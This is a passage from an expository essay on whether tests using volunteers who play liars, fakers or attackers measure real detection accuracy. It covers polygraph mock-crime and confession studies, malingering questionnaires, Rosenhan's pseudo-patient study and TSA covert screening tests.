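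To explain the rest, the three researchers scored each experiment 0 or 1 on three features. An experiment scored 1 for subjects if it used people other than students, 1 for incentives if guilty and innocent volunteers had equal and fairly strong reasons to pass, and 1 for decision rules if the examiners scored the recordings as they would in real cases. All three features correlated with higher accuracy, at 0.61 for subjects, 0.73 for incentives and 0.67 for decision rules, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together they could account for as much as 65% of the variation.

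That 65% is less impressive than it sounds, because with only 14 experiments, three features unrelated to accuracy would be expected to account for about 23% of the variation by chance. The features also tended to occur together. Five of the experiments scored 1 on all three, four scored 0 on all three, and every experiment with non-students also had strong incentives. Nobody can tell from these data whether the money, the people or the scoring made the difference. Kircher and colleagues warned that they had not shown cause and effect, and that small changes to their criteria could greatly change the correlations.

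They had a plausible explanation, though. Students know how psychology experiments work and feel at ease in a university, and losing $20 means less to most of them than to a prisoner or someone out of work. The highest accuracies came from mixed groups that included prison inmates and former offenders. But in one experiment, threatening some volunteers with a painful electric shock if they failed made no difference to accuracy.

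In another experiment in the review, the volunteers were student actors. The experimenter told them to try to seem innocent through method acting, which means drawing on their own memories to create an emotion. The polygraph still identified all 12 guilty actors. But the actors had not learned how the test compares reactions to the two kinds of question, and a spy trained to beat the polygraph might have.

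The most realistic experiment used real cheating instead of a mock crime. Ginton and colleagues gave 21 Israeli policemen a required aptitude test and let them mark their own answers. Chemically treated answer sheets secretly recorded who had changed their answers. The policemen then learned that they were under suspicion and that their careers might depend on a polygraph test. None of them knew about the experiment, and those who cheated did so for their own reasons, so they were real liars whose guilt was known. But only two of the 15 who agreed to take the polygraph test had cheated. The National Research Council found no other experiment on specific incidents with stakes that mattered outside the polygraph room, and judged this one too small to be useful. Kircher and colleagues doubted that many researchers would copy it, because entrapping people without their knowledge may breach ethical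 standards.

Honts and colleagues later analysed 138 datasets on the comparison question test, nearly ten times as many as Kircher's team had, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the motivation of the people tested. This is the best argument for realistic mock crimes, and it suggests that experiments with bored students understate the polygraph's accuracy. But accuracy may not keep rising when the penalty is prison, because innocent suspects fear prison too, and only real cases could settle the question.

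### Cases confirmed by confession

To study real cases, researchers need suspects whose guilt or innocence has since become clear, and the usual proof is a confession. The National Research Council's example of 300 guilty suspects showed how this could raise a detection rate from 67% to 86%. The distortion can be much worse if police interrogate only those who fail the polygraph, which is standard practice according to Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*

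Suppose, with invented numbers, that police use a worthless polygraph which half of all people fail, whether guilty or not. They investigate 400 crimes with two suspects each, one of whom is guilty. They test the suspects one at a time in random order, stop as soon as someone fails, and interrogate that person. Half of the guilty people they interrogate confess, and nobody else does. Each confession proves one suspect guilty and clears the other.

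| | All tests | Tests confirmed by a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed | 150 | 75 |
| Guilty, passed | 150 | 0 |
| Innocent, passed | 150 | 25 |
| Innocent, failed | 150 | 0 |
| Verdicts that are right | 50% | 100% |

A researcher who collected only cases confirmed by confession would conclude that the polygraph never makes a mistake. Police never interrogate guilty suspects who pass, and when an innocent suspect fails, they stop testing and never get a confession from the real culprit. A second examiner who scored the same recordings without knowing the facts of the case would not fix this, because the sample leaves out the misleading recordings.

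Krapohl and colleagues, who had all worked in US government polygraph organisations, objected to part of this argument. They wrote that investigators in the United States usually decide who takes the test and don't necessarily stop after one failure, because a crime may have several culprits. If the police in the example tested both suspects every time, the confirmed cases would include 100 innocent people, half of whom had failed. The researcher would then discover the false alarms, but the polygraph would still seem to catch every guilty suspect.

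Patrick and Iacono found a similar pattern in police files from Vancouver. Examiners who scored the recordings without other information correctly identified 98% of guilty suspects, but did little better than chance with innocent ones. The polygraph may still have been useful there. Krapohl and colleagues suggest that the police may have made the test hard to pass, accepting many false alarms so that few guilty people would escape detection.

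Whether some of the Vancouver results count as errors also depends on how guilt is defined. One suspect denied stealing a diamond ring and failed the test. Under questioning, he said his brother had stolen it and he had only sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted this as a false alarm because he had answered the question truthfully. Honts argued that the man had intended to deceive the police about the theft, so the polygraph had detected a real intent to deceive. A mock crime avoids this dispute because the script makes each volunteer either the thief or a bystander.

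Several researchers have tried to measure how much difference confessions make. Horvath took the polygraph records of 112 suspects from a police agency, some verified by a confession and some unverified, and had ten examiners score them without knowing which were which. The examiners' decisions did not differ between the two groups. Raskin and colleagues found that suspects who confessed to the US Secret Service scored about 20% more deceptive than unconfirmed suspects whom examiners had judged deceptive, but the unconfirmed suspects were also well past the threshold for failing. Neither comparison addresses the main worry, because the only sign of guilt in an unverified case is the examiner's verdict, so a guilty person who passed would be counted as truthful.

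Krapohl and colleagues improved on this by using guilty suspects exposed by other evidence, such as a surveillance tape or a urine test. They searched the files of US Army criminal investigators, who carried out 3,349 polygraph examinations between January 1995 and early February 1997 and obtained 1,146 confessions. Guilty suspects who had confessed were no easier to detect than those caught by other means, which is some evidence that using confessions doesn't inflate measured accuracy much. But Army investigators questioned all suspects days before the test, and those who confessed during that questioning usually never took it, so the results may not apply to police forces that use the polygraph earlier.

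The critic David Lykken proposed a cleaner study. The FBI would give polygraph tests as usual but set the results aside without interrogating anyone. A panel would later use all the other evidence to decide who was guilty, and researchers would compare its decisions with the polygraph recordings. Krapohl and colleagues thought this interesting but impractical, because the FBI was unlikely to ignore one of its tools while investigating serious crimes.

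### Similar accuracy, different reactions

In its 2003 review, the National Research Council compared studies by an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person gets a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 for seven sets of field data, a difference that sampling error could explain. In the laboratory, concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but this could also be due to chance.

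If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.86 means their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. This is the same separation as in the earlier example, where the detector caught 59% of attackers at a false alarm rate of 10%. But among individual studies with a false alarm rate of roughly 10%, the detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%.

Many polygraph researchers think mock crimes work because laboratory and field results are similar. Krapohl and Dutton (2005) wrote that the evidence gave grounds for "optimism regarding cautious generalization". The council was less convinced and thought both figures probably overstated accuracy in practice. Laboratory studies use well-kept equipment, skilled examiners and clear-cut cases, and they test people straight after the mock crime. Medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary use than in early trials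 for similar reasons. Field studies are biased by the selection of confirmed cases, and by examiners who already suspect someone and may conduct the test in a way that confirms their suspicion. The laboratory and field figures could therefore be similar even if both are too high.

Newer experiments have produced similar figures. In the 2015 mock crime with 250 volunteers, guilt accounted for about 37% of the variation in a computer's scores and 29% of the variation in a human examiner's. If the groups were equal in size and their scores followed bell-shaped curves, this corresponds to accuracy indexes of about 0.86 and 0.82. In 2019, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argued that the polygraph still had a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. Honts and colleagues responded with their 2021 analysis, which found an average correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the verdict, counting inconclusive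 results. They concluded that the test can be accurate and that experimental results carry over to real use, though they wrote that problems within the profession lower accuracy in practice. One of the three researchers worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology.

The best support for laboratory research comes from lie detection without a polygraph. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) combined 144 samples of people who had lied or told the truth. For each sample, researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lies from several cues, such as what people said and how they behaved. Hartwig and Bond estimated that these formulas would correctly judge about 68% of new statements, compared with roughly 54% for people using their own judgement.

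They then tested the common complaint that laboratory lies are too trivial to count. If that were true, lies should be easier to detect when more depends on them. The correlation between actual and predicted lying was 0.55 for highly motivated liars, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for those with no special motive, and these differences could be due to chance. The results also did not clearly depend on whether people were students, felt strong emotion, or spoke in an interview or a monologue.

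Hartwig and Bond suggested that a tense situation affects truthful people as much as liars, so the difference between them stays the same. An earlier review by Bond and DePaulo had found that motivated people seemed more deceptive whether or not they were lying. Even if pressure shifts both groups equally, it changes the error rates of a detector with a fixed threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising harmless people's scores by half a standard deviation increased the false alarm rate from 10% to 22%. If pressure raised guilty people's scores by the same amount, the detection rate would rise from 59% to 76%. A tester would have to reset the threshold using truthful people under the same pressure.

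These findings don't show that polygraph experiments are valid, because Hartwig and Bond excluded physiological measurements. Their evidence on high stakes is also limited. Only 16 of the 144 samples involved highly motivated liars, mostly in criminal investigations, where researchers can't assign people to be guilty or innocent. The results show that lies are about equally detectable in different settings, but the cues that give them away could still differ between settings, because each study fitted its formula to its own data. Hartwig and Bond mention this possibility, which other researchers had raised about high-stakes lies, but leave it for future work.

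Pollina, Dollins and colleagues (2004), in *Comparison of polygraph data obtained from individuals involved in mock crimes*, compared 55 volunteers in a mock crime with 67 criminal suspects whose guilt or innocence had been confirmed. The physical reactions of the two groups differed markedly, but logistic regression distinguished guilty from innocent people with similar accuracy in both. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy of ten percentage points.

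If the result is right, it supports using mock crimes to estimate how well a polygraph could work once examiners have adjusted their scoring to real suspects. It gives less support to the equal-signals assumption, because volunteers and suspects produced different signals. Logistic regression finds the weighting of reactions that best separates liars from truthful people in a given set of data, and the best weighting for volunteers may be a poor one for suspects. Training a detector entirely on role-players, as iBorderCtrl did, carries the same risk.

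## Tests for faked illness: instructed fakers against real ones

Psychologists who test for faked illness meet suspected fakers far more often than airport screeners meet hijackers, so they can give the same test to suspects and to volunteers told to fake. Malingering is deliberately inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for outside gain, such as compensation or a lighter sentence. *Detection of malingering* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) cites surveys that put the rate at about 15% among people referred for legal reasons and about 7% among other referrals.

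Researchers check malingering tests in two main ways. In a simulation design, they tell some volunteers to fake an illness and compare their answers with those of people who answer honestly. In a known-groups comparison, they compare patients who seem genuine with people from courts, prisons or hospitals who were judged to be malingering on other evidence. Simulation has the same advantages and drawbacks as a mock crime. In a known-groups comparison the stakes are real, but the researcher has to trust whoever decided which people were faking.

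Psychologists study malingerers, who fake symptoms despite being told to be honest, by recruiting volunteers who fake because a researcher told them to. They call this the simulation-malingering paradox. It would not matter if both groups faked in the same way, because the tests are designed to detect feigning, meaning made-up symptoms, and not the motive behind it. Volunteers in these studies do make up symptoms, whereas those in the FAST trials had no harmful intent for a sensor to detect.

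Most of the tests rely on fakers not knowing which symptoms are rare and so tending to claim too many of them. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (MMPI-2), a personality questionnaire with 567 true-or-false items, has a scale called F, with 60 items that ordinary people rarely endorse. A newer scale, Fp, has 27 items that psychiatric patients rarely endorse either. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS), which Richard Rogers and two colleagues published in 1992, uses the same idea. An interviewer asks 172 questions, some about absurd symptoms or symptoms that seldom occur together, and also notes whether the person's behavior matches their claims. The theory is clearer than the one behind the polygraph, but it only covers fakers who don't know what real patients report.

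### Healthy people and patients

The choice of honest comparison group can distort a simulation study as badly as the choice of fakers. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) combined more than 70 studies of the MMPI-2, in which the fakers were mostly volunteers. On the F scale, fakers scored on average 4.05 standard deviations above healthy people but only 2.21 above psychiatric patients. The smaller figure is the useful one because psychologists need to tell fakers from patients.

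If all the scores follow bell curves of equal width and both comparisons use the same fakers, patients average roughly 1.84 standard deviations above healthy people. A threshold that flags 10% of healthy people would then flag about 71% of genuine patients. The Fp scale was an attempt to reduce these false alarms, and it separated fakers from patients by 1.90 standard deviations.

The SIRS has a milder form of the same weakness. *Evaluating the Gold Standard*, Green and Rosenfeld's review of 26 studies, found that the interview misclassified genuine patients as fakers significantly more often than it did people without an illness. The interview also raised more false alarms and caught more fakers than its manual had reported.

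### Volunteers and suspects on the same interview

Green and Rosenfeld also found that the SIRS classified people more accurately in studies where the fakers were volunteers than in studies of suspected malingerers. This could be because volunteers overact, or because real malingerers are more careful when they have more to lose.

But errors in sorting the suspects could produce the same gap. Suppose the SIRS flags 80% of fakers, whether or not anyone told them to fake, and 5% of honest patients. If a fifth of the "malingerers" in a known-groups study are actually honest, the SIRS will flag only 65% of the group. A researcher might wrongly blame the drop from 80% to 65% on the volunteers' acting.

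Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of faker more closely. They gave a Chinese version of the SIRS-2, the revised edition of the interview, to 40 students told to fake mental illness and given some information about common symptoms. They also gave it to 20 people at forensic psychiatric centres whom experts had judged to be malingering after interviewing them and reading police information. Two groups of honest patients served as comparisons. The table gives average scores on five of the scales.

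| Scale | Students told to fake | Honest inpatients | Suspected malingerers | Honest forensic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable or absurd symptoms | 9.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Odd combinations of symptoms | 11.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Rare symptoms | 10.2 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Subtle symptoms | 13.9 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 7.9 |
| Severity of symptoms | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The honest groups had similar scores, but the students faked differently from the suspects. The students claimed about twice as many absurd symptoms. The suspects claimed at least as many subtle symptoms, which a layman might not connect with mental illness, and described their symptoms as more severe. Based on these averages and their standard deviations, the absurd-symptoms scale separated students from inpatients by about 3.4 standard deviations, and suspects from honest forensic cases by about 1.9. The severity scale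 separated students by about 1.0 and suspects by about 2.2. A psychologist who used the students to choose which scales to rely on would have picked the wrong ones for the suspects.

The samples are small, and the experts may have suspected people because they described extreme distress. The paper's overall detection rates are also hard to use, because it puts the rate for students at 20% in one place and shows 24 of 40 caught in another. Both figures are below the 85% it gives for suspected malingerers, whereas Green and Rosenfeld found the opposite across 26 studies. Volunteers can evidently be easier or harder to catch than suspects, depending on what the volunteers are told and who identifies the suspects.

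De Marchi and Balboni (2018), in *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, studied both instructed fakers and suspected real ones in prisons in northern Italy. They used three tests: a pair of MMPI-2 scales, a nine-item scale called Negative Impression Management, and a questionnaire called the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS). All three distinguished inmates told to fake from inmates answering honestly, but only the SIMS distinguished 22 suspected malingerers from 35 genuine patients.

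This is weaker evidence against simulation than it first appears, because the suspected malingerers were an odd group. They had received a psychiatric diagnosis only after going to prison, and had scored below the cut-off on a checklist of psychiatric symptoms a few days before the main tests. Someone faking an illness would normally report many symptoms on such a checklist. De Marchi and Balboni excluded three inmates who had a prison diagnosis and did report many symptoms, and these were arguably better suspects than the 22 they kept.

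The suspects also had no clear reason to fake during the study, because their answers were anonymous and could not benefit them. De Marchi and Balboni replied that malingering becomes a habit once started. But many malingerers seem to fake for a specific purpose and stop when it no longer helps them, and prisoners seeking parole often hide real symptoms. There may therefore have been few fakers among the suspects for the two failed tests to detect.

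### Coaching, warnings and money

A defendant can prepare for a test by reading about it or asking a lawyer, so researchers have coached some volunteers to see how much this helps. In *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*, Van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues combined 31 studies of the SIMS and concluded that it still detects coached fakers fairly well. Its main weakness was false alarms, including among people with schizophrenia or intellectual disability. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* mentions research suggesting that coaching also does little to help fakers beat the SIRS.

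The source of a faker's knowledge may matter more than coaching. De Marchi and Balboni cite evidence that the SIMS works less well on graduate students in psychology than on less educated fakers. A volunteer who has read an information sheet is probably closer to the less educated fakers. A defendant who has spent months on a ward with psychotic patients may have learned things that no information sheet contains.

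Some coached volunteers also fake too weakly to fool a court. Norton and Ryba asked coached volunteers to pretend to be unfit to stand trial. Many triggered the scales that screen for faking, but their answers to the other questions showed at most mild impairment, so a court would have found them fit anyway. Counting them as successful detections makes a test look more useful than it is, because the fakers who matter are those who would otherwise have been found unfit.

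Warnings had a larger effect in an experiment with the Self-Report Symptom Inventory, another questionnaire for exaggerated symptoms. Volunteers faked post-traumatic stress disorder in either a criminal or a civil setting, and some in each setting were first warned about the consequences of faking. The questionnaire flagged 59% of the warned fakers in the criminal setting, compared with 86% to 89% in the other groups. The warning made no such difference in the civil setting, so it seems to have worked only when the volunteers could imagine high stakes. Real defendants know the consequences of being caught, and many hear about them from their lawyers. The 59% is therefore probably the better estimate of how often the questionnaire would catch fakers in criminal cases, even though the volunteers had nothing real to lose.

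Evidence about people with real money at stake is indirect. Rogers and colleagues found that people involved in lawsuits scored on average 0.43 standard deviations higher on the MMPI-2's indicators of faking than people who were not. Volunteers told to fake score about two standard deviations above patients, so we would see about this difference if a fifth of the litigants faked as volunteers do and the rest were honest. We could also see it if every litigant exaggerated a little, or if people who sue are more distressed. Nobody knows which litigants were faking, so the comparison cannot give a detection rate, and Rogers and colleagues left such data out when they calculated how well the scales detect feigning.

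### Who counts as a known malingerer

Known-groups studies often identify malingerers with another malingering test. Malingerers who fool that test never enter the malingering group, which creates a bias much like the one that confessions cause in polygraph research.

In an invented example, a hospital has 200 honest patients and 100 malingerers, 50 who overact and 50 who are careful. An established test flags 80% of those who overact, 20% of the careful ones and no honest patients. Researchers use its results to check a new test, which flags 90% of those who overact, 30% of the careful ones and 5% of honest patients. Within each group, the two tests' errors are independent.

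| | Actual performance of the new test | Performance in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| False alarm rate | 10 of 200 (5%) | 31 of 250 (12%) |

The detection rate comes out too high because most of the careful malingerers are missing from the malingering group. They are among the honest patients instead, so when the new test catches one, that counts as a false alarm. The new test could be better than the old one at spotting careful malingerers and score lower because of it.

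Published detection rates for the SIRS interview and its revision, the SIRS-2, vary widely. Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology* describes a study by Tarescavage and Glassmire of criminal defendants in a high-security psychiatric hospital. They identified 39 presumed fakers, mainly by high scores on the M-FAST, a short screening interview that looks for much the same signs as the SIRS. The original SIRS caught 34 of the 39 (87%), and the SIRS-2 caught 21 (54%). In another study of forensic patients, cited in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, the SIRS caught 47% and the SIRS-2 caught 37%. The publisher's page for the SIRS-2, PAR's *SIRS 2*, gives 80%.

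The revision deliberately made it harder to classify someone as faking, because the original had wrongly flagged many trauma patients at a clinic in Dallas. That explains part of the difference between editions, but it can't explain the 40-point gap between the two studies of the original SIRS. Fakers who score very high on a similar interview should be easy for the SIRS to catch, so we probably can't learn much from the 87% about fakers who would get past both interviews.

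Researchers can reduce sorting errors by dropping everyone whose result on the first test is unclear, and specialists recommend sorting at least 90% of the remaining people correctly. This keeps most honest people out of the malingering group, but it also removes the borderline cases, where psychologists most need help.

Some tests can detect faking without relying on the person's account of their symptoms. In a memory test with two choices per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing. With 50 questions, the chance of guessing 17 or fewer correctly is about 1.6%, so a person who scores that low very likely knew many of the answers and avoided them. The method misses fakers who aim for a poor but believable score, and it does not work for faked hallucinations or depression.

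The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on the share of malingerers among those tested, which is unknown. PAR states that more than 90% of the people whom the SIRS-2 flags are faking, but this assumes that 31.8% of those tested are malingerers and that the false alarm rate is 2.5%. If only 7% are malingerers, 71% of those flagged are faking. If 15% are malingerers, and the test has the lower detection rate of 37% and the false alarm rate of 5.7% found among forensic patients, about 53% of those flagged are faking. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025), which covers 1,300 people evaluated in Kentucky, notes that malingering rates differ widely between legal settings. Psychologists can count only the malingerers they recognise, so all such rates depend on the detection methods they are supposed to help evaluate.

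### Rosenhan's pseudo-patients

The best-known experiment with faked illness tested hospitals instead of questionnaires. In 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *On Being Sane in Insane Places* that eight healthy people went to 12 American psychiatric hospitals and complained of hearing voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They gave false names, and some gave false occupations, but otherwise they described their own lives. Every hospital admitted them, almost always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They then behaved normally, and the hospitals released them after an average of 19 days, usually as having "schizophrenia in remission". No staff member seems to have recognised an impostor, though some of the other patients did.

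Rosenhan concluded that psychiatrists could not tell the sane from the insane. Robert Spitzer, who later led the revision of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, replied in 1975 that the experiment did not test this. He repeated an analogy from fellow psychiatrist Seymour Kety. If someone secretly drank a quart of blood and vomited it up in an emergency room, the doctors would probably diagnose a bleeding ulcer, but their mistake would not show that doctors can't diagnose ulcers. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them, and most people who report voices and ask for help are not pretending. Spitzer also argued that hospitals rarely discharged patients with schizophrenia as "in remission", so giving the fake patients that label suggested that the doctors had noticed how normal they were.

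Spitzer was right about diagnosis. A test of whether psychiatrists can recognise schizophrenia needs people who have it and people who don't, all answering as honestly as they can. The pseudo-patients showed only that a healthy person could get into a hospital by claiming to hear voices. As with an inspector's imitation bomb, it made no difference to this result that they were volunteers. Their long stays are harder for Spitzer to explain, because they stopped faking once they were admitted.

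In the second part of the study, Rosenhan warned a teaching hospital that one or more pseudo-patients would try to get in over the next three months, but he sent none. Staff rated how likely each of 193 new patients was to be a pseudo-patient. For 41 of the patients, at least one staff member was highly confident that they were faking, and for 23, at least one psychiatrist suspected it.

If all 193 patients were genuine, the staff's false alarm rate was 21%, or 12% counting only psychiatrists. The simplest explanation is that the warning lowered their threshold for suspicion. But Rosenhan had no ratings from before the warning, so we don't know how much the threshold changed. He also didn't establish that all the patients were genuine. If 7% of them were malingering, as in the surveys of ordinary referrals, the hospital had about 14 real fakers, and some of the suspicions may have been correct.

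Later research cast doubt on Rosenhan's account of the first part. The journalist Susannah Cahalan spent years looking for the pseudo-patients for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). She found only two besides Rosenhan himself. One, whose results Rosenhan had left out of the paper, remembered his hospital stay as a good experience. Cahalan suspected that Rosenhan had invented some of the others, but could not prove it.

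She also obtained the records of Rosenhan's own admission. According to them, he told the doctors that he had put copper pots over his ears to shut out the noises and that he had thought about suicide. This was much more alarming than hearing three odd words, and would have given a doctor good reason to keep him in. If the records are accurate, the only case that anyone has been able to check in detail does not support even the narrow finding that a single invented symptom could get someone into hospital.

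## Covert tests with real weapons and staged network intrusions

Polygraph examiners, and psychologists who test for faked illness, look for something inside a person that a volunteer may not have. Airport checkpoints and computer networks are easier to test with people playing attackers, because the detectors mostly look for things that an attacker has to carry or do. A weapon looks the same on an X-ray whoever packed it, and a command that copies a list of passwords leaves the same record whoever types it.

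This argument covers the object and the machine, but a detection rate also depends on which item the inspector brings, where he hides it, how much he knows about the checkpoint, and whether the screeners expect him.

Testers can also lose the benefit of a realistic object by discarding results. The 2008 GAO audit reported that when TSA inspectors blamed a failure on the equipment, they left the cause out of their records and declared the whole test invalid. If the machine was faulty, discarding the test hides the fact that a live bomb would have passed too. The detection rate from the remaining tests measures the screeners' performance more than that of the checkpoint as a whole.

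### Choosing the item and the hiding place

A TSA covert test follows a written scenario that specifies the item, how to hide it, and whether it goes on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. According to the 2019 GAO audit, the TSA's two testing offices chose their scenarios differently. The office that looked for vulnerabilities used current intelligence about terrorist methods and considered only attacks that would kill people if real. The office that checked whether screeners followed procedures relied on its staff's judgement about which steps screeners often got wrong. Only one of this second office's 30 scenarios for fiscal year 2017 used the fast lane for passengers whom the TSA considers low-risk, although the TSA's risk assessment listed 20 attacks that could use it. If terrorists prefer the fast lane, we can learn little from the average over the other 29 scenarios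 about how often screeners would stop them.

Hiding test items better also lowers the detection rate, even if the screeners haven't changed. AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners* (2007), a reprinted *USA Today* article based on a classified TSA report, said screeners missed about 75% of fake bombs in Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare. A TSA spokeswoman said that testers used to put a gun or a large assembled bomb in an otherwise empty briefcase, and that the new tests were much harder. "We want to have higher failure rates," she said, because they showed that the agency was raising its standards.

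According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, when officers begin to find the test items consistently, testers start again with more difficult ones. This is sensible for training, but it makes the detection rate hard to interpret, because the rate could stay flat for ten years while the screeners improved a great deal. GAO's 2008 audit describes a better arrangement for tracking performance, in which every airport ran a set mix of basic, intermediate and advanced tests for six months. Even then, the TSA planned no performance measures for the hardest tests, because it expected low pass rates.

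### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

Undercover investigators from the DHS inspector general's office smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), which ABC News published on 1 June 2015. The article attributed the figure to officials who knew the findings. In one test, the tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive on his body.

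The secretary of homeland security would not confirm the figure because the results were classified, but he said he took them very seriously, according to GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015). He also ordered retraining and moved the agency's acting head to another job. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* reports that government officials did confirm the results to CNN.

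Three detections in 70 tests is a rate of about 4%. If the tests were independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain the result. The inspector general, John Roth, gave no number in public, but he told Congress that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports his auditors had visited (Roth 2015, *TSA*). ABC had reported dozens. The auditors found failures in the technology, the procedures and the screeners' work. Roth also said the TSA's internal tests had given similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

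The main objection to such figures is that the testers know too much. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that its testers were "super terrorists" who knew the agency's protocols and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could. The TSA describes its testers as experts with extensive inside knowledge. If real terrorists know less, the tests underestimate how often screeners would catch them.

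Roth rejected this objection for the 2015 tests. He said that ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training" had carried them out in real working conditions. The auditors probably knew a little more than that suggests, because their office had done eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, by Roth's count in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016). Still, they were far less expert than Pistole's super terrorists, and screeners missed nearly everything they brought.

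Real attackers may have inside knowledge too. Roth's office checked more than 900,000 airport workers with access to secure areas against a government database of people linked to terrorism, and found 73 with terrorism-related codes and active credentials. These matches make it harder to dismiss a test on the grounds that the tester knew how the checkpoint worked, although a match doesn't prove that someone is dangerous.

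Roth also listed genuine attackers, but their cases can't supply a detection rate for comparison. Richard Reid, who had explosives in his shoes, boarded his Miami-bound flight in France. The man who tried to blow up an airliner with a non-metallic bomb on Christmas Day 2009 boarded in Amsterdam. Neither had passed a TSA checkpoint. Intelligence agencies uncovered the 2006 plot to use liquid explosives, and the 2010 bombs hidden in printer cartridges were on cargo planes. Each attacker used an unusual device or hiding place, which suggests what testers should try, but the cases are too few and too different to show how often American screeners would catch a real bomb.

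### Screeners who know a test is coming

Forewarning can inflate the detection rate even when the bomb is realistic. The TSA had evidence of this because staff at each airport ran tests, and visiting teams from headquarters ran the same scenarios to check the results. GAO found that in three successive six-month periods starting in fiscal year 2017, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of the local testers than of the headquarters testers. The gap, whose size is secret, exceeded the limit that the TSA had set for reliable results.

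GAO's auditors found signs that screeners could recognise local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed numerous headquarters tests. Forewarning may not explain the whole gap, though. About 80 local teams assembled their own imitation bombs and bags, partly from things they bought themselves, and some of these may have been easier to find.

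In tests of checked luggage, the local and headquarters figures were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. Staff who screen checked luggage usually work out of passengers' sight, so this result would fit the explanation that screeners got most of their warning from seeing the testers and their supervisors. GAO did not test this explanation.

The office that looked for vulnerabilities took more care to keep its tests secret. Its testers had cover stories for their trips and could not return to the same airport within a set period. Because word spreads quickly, they told the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after the first round. The analysts also excluded results from any officer who had already faced the same item.

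Frequent testing can change the performance it is meant to measure. In 2006, screeners at San Francisco found about 80% of fake bombs, far more than those in Los Angeles or Chicago. San Francisco tested its screeners several times a day, which made them both more suspicious and better at recognising bomb parts, according to the classified report. In signal detection terms, suspicion lowers the threshold for flagging a bag, while better recognition increases the separation between bombs and harmless luggage. Both would help against a real bomb, provided that screeners were as alert then as they were during the tests. That is a fair assumption at an airport with daily tests, but the result of one announced test a year would reflect performance only on an unusual day.

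Forewarning had a clearer effect in a June 2003 exercise at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes and stores uranium parts for nuclear weapons. The guards defeated mock attackers in all four scenarios, although computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose at least two. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two of the guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the exercise. The attackers had played their part properly, but the result did not show whether the guards could stop an assault they hadn't seen in advance. Someone noticed the problem only because the result could be compared with a prediction, which most covert tests lack.

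### Bombs added to X-ray images

The TSA can also test screeners without sending anyone to the airport. Its Threat Image Projection system randomly adds pictures of bombs and bomb parts to X-ray images of passengers' carry-on bags. The TSA says it has tens of thousands of these pictures, adds new ones based on intelligence, and tailors screeners' training to what they miss.

With this method, the screener has no tester or familiar test bag to recognise, and no supervisor stands at the checkpoint. The clutter in the bag and the queue behind it are real. The agency can run far more of these tests than it could with inspectors, so it can estimate detection rates for individual screeners and types of bomb. It could also estimate the false alarm rate, because almost every bag without an added picture is free of bombs.

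But the system tests only whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen. Because the picture is already in the library, the system can't show whether the machine would have produced a clear image of a real bomb, or whether an officer would find the bomb when searching the bag. It also doesn't test body scanners or pat-downs, so it couldn't have revealed the weakness exposed by the tester who got through in 2015 after setting off an alarm.

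The added pictures also have to look natural. If they have sharper edges than real objects, or appear at impossible angles, screeners may learn to spot the editing. They would then do well on the pictures without getting better at finding bombs, much as the iBorderCtrl network might have learned to recognise people reciting a script.

### What the TSA did with the results

A test that finds a weakness is useful only if someone fixes the weakness. GAO reported in 2008 that inspectors had made 43 recommendations after covert tests between March 2003 and June 2007, and that the office in charge of screening had acted on 25 of them. For the other 18, it had either done nothing or taken steps of unclear relevance. The TSA also had no process for retesting to see whether a change had worked.

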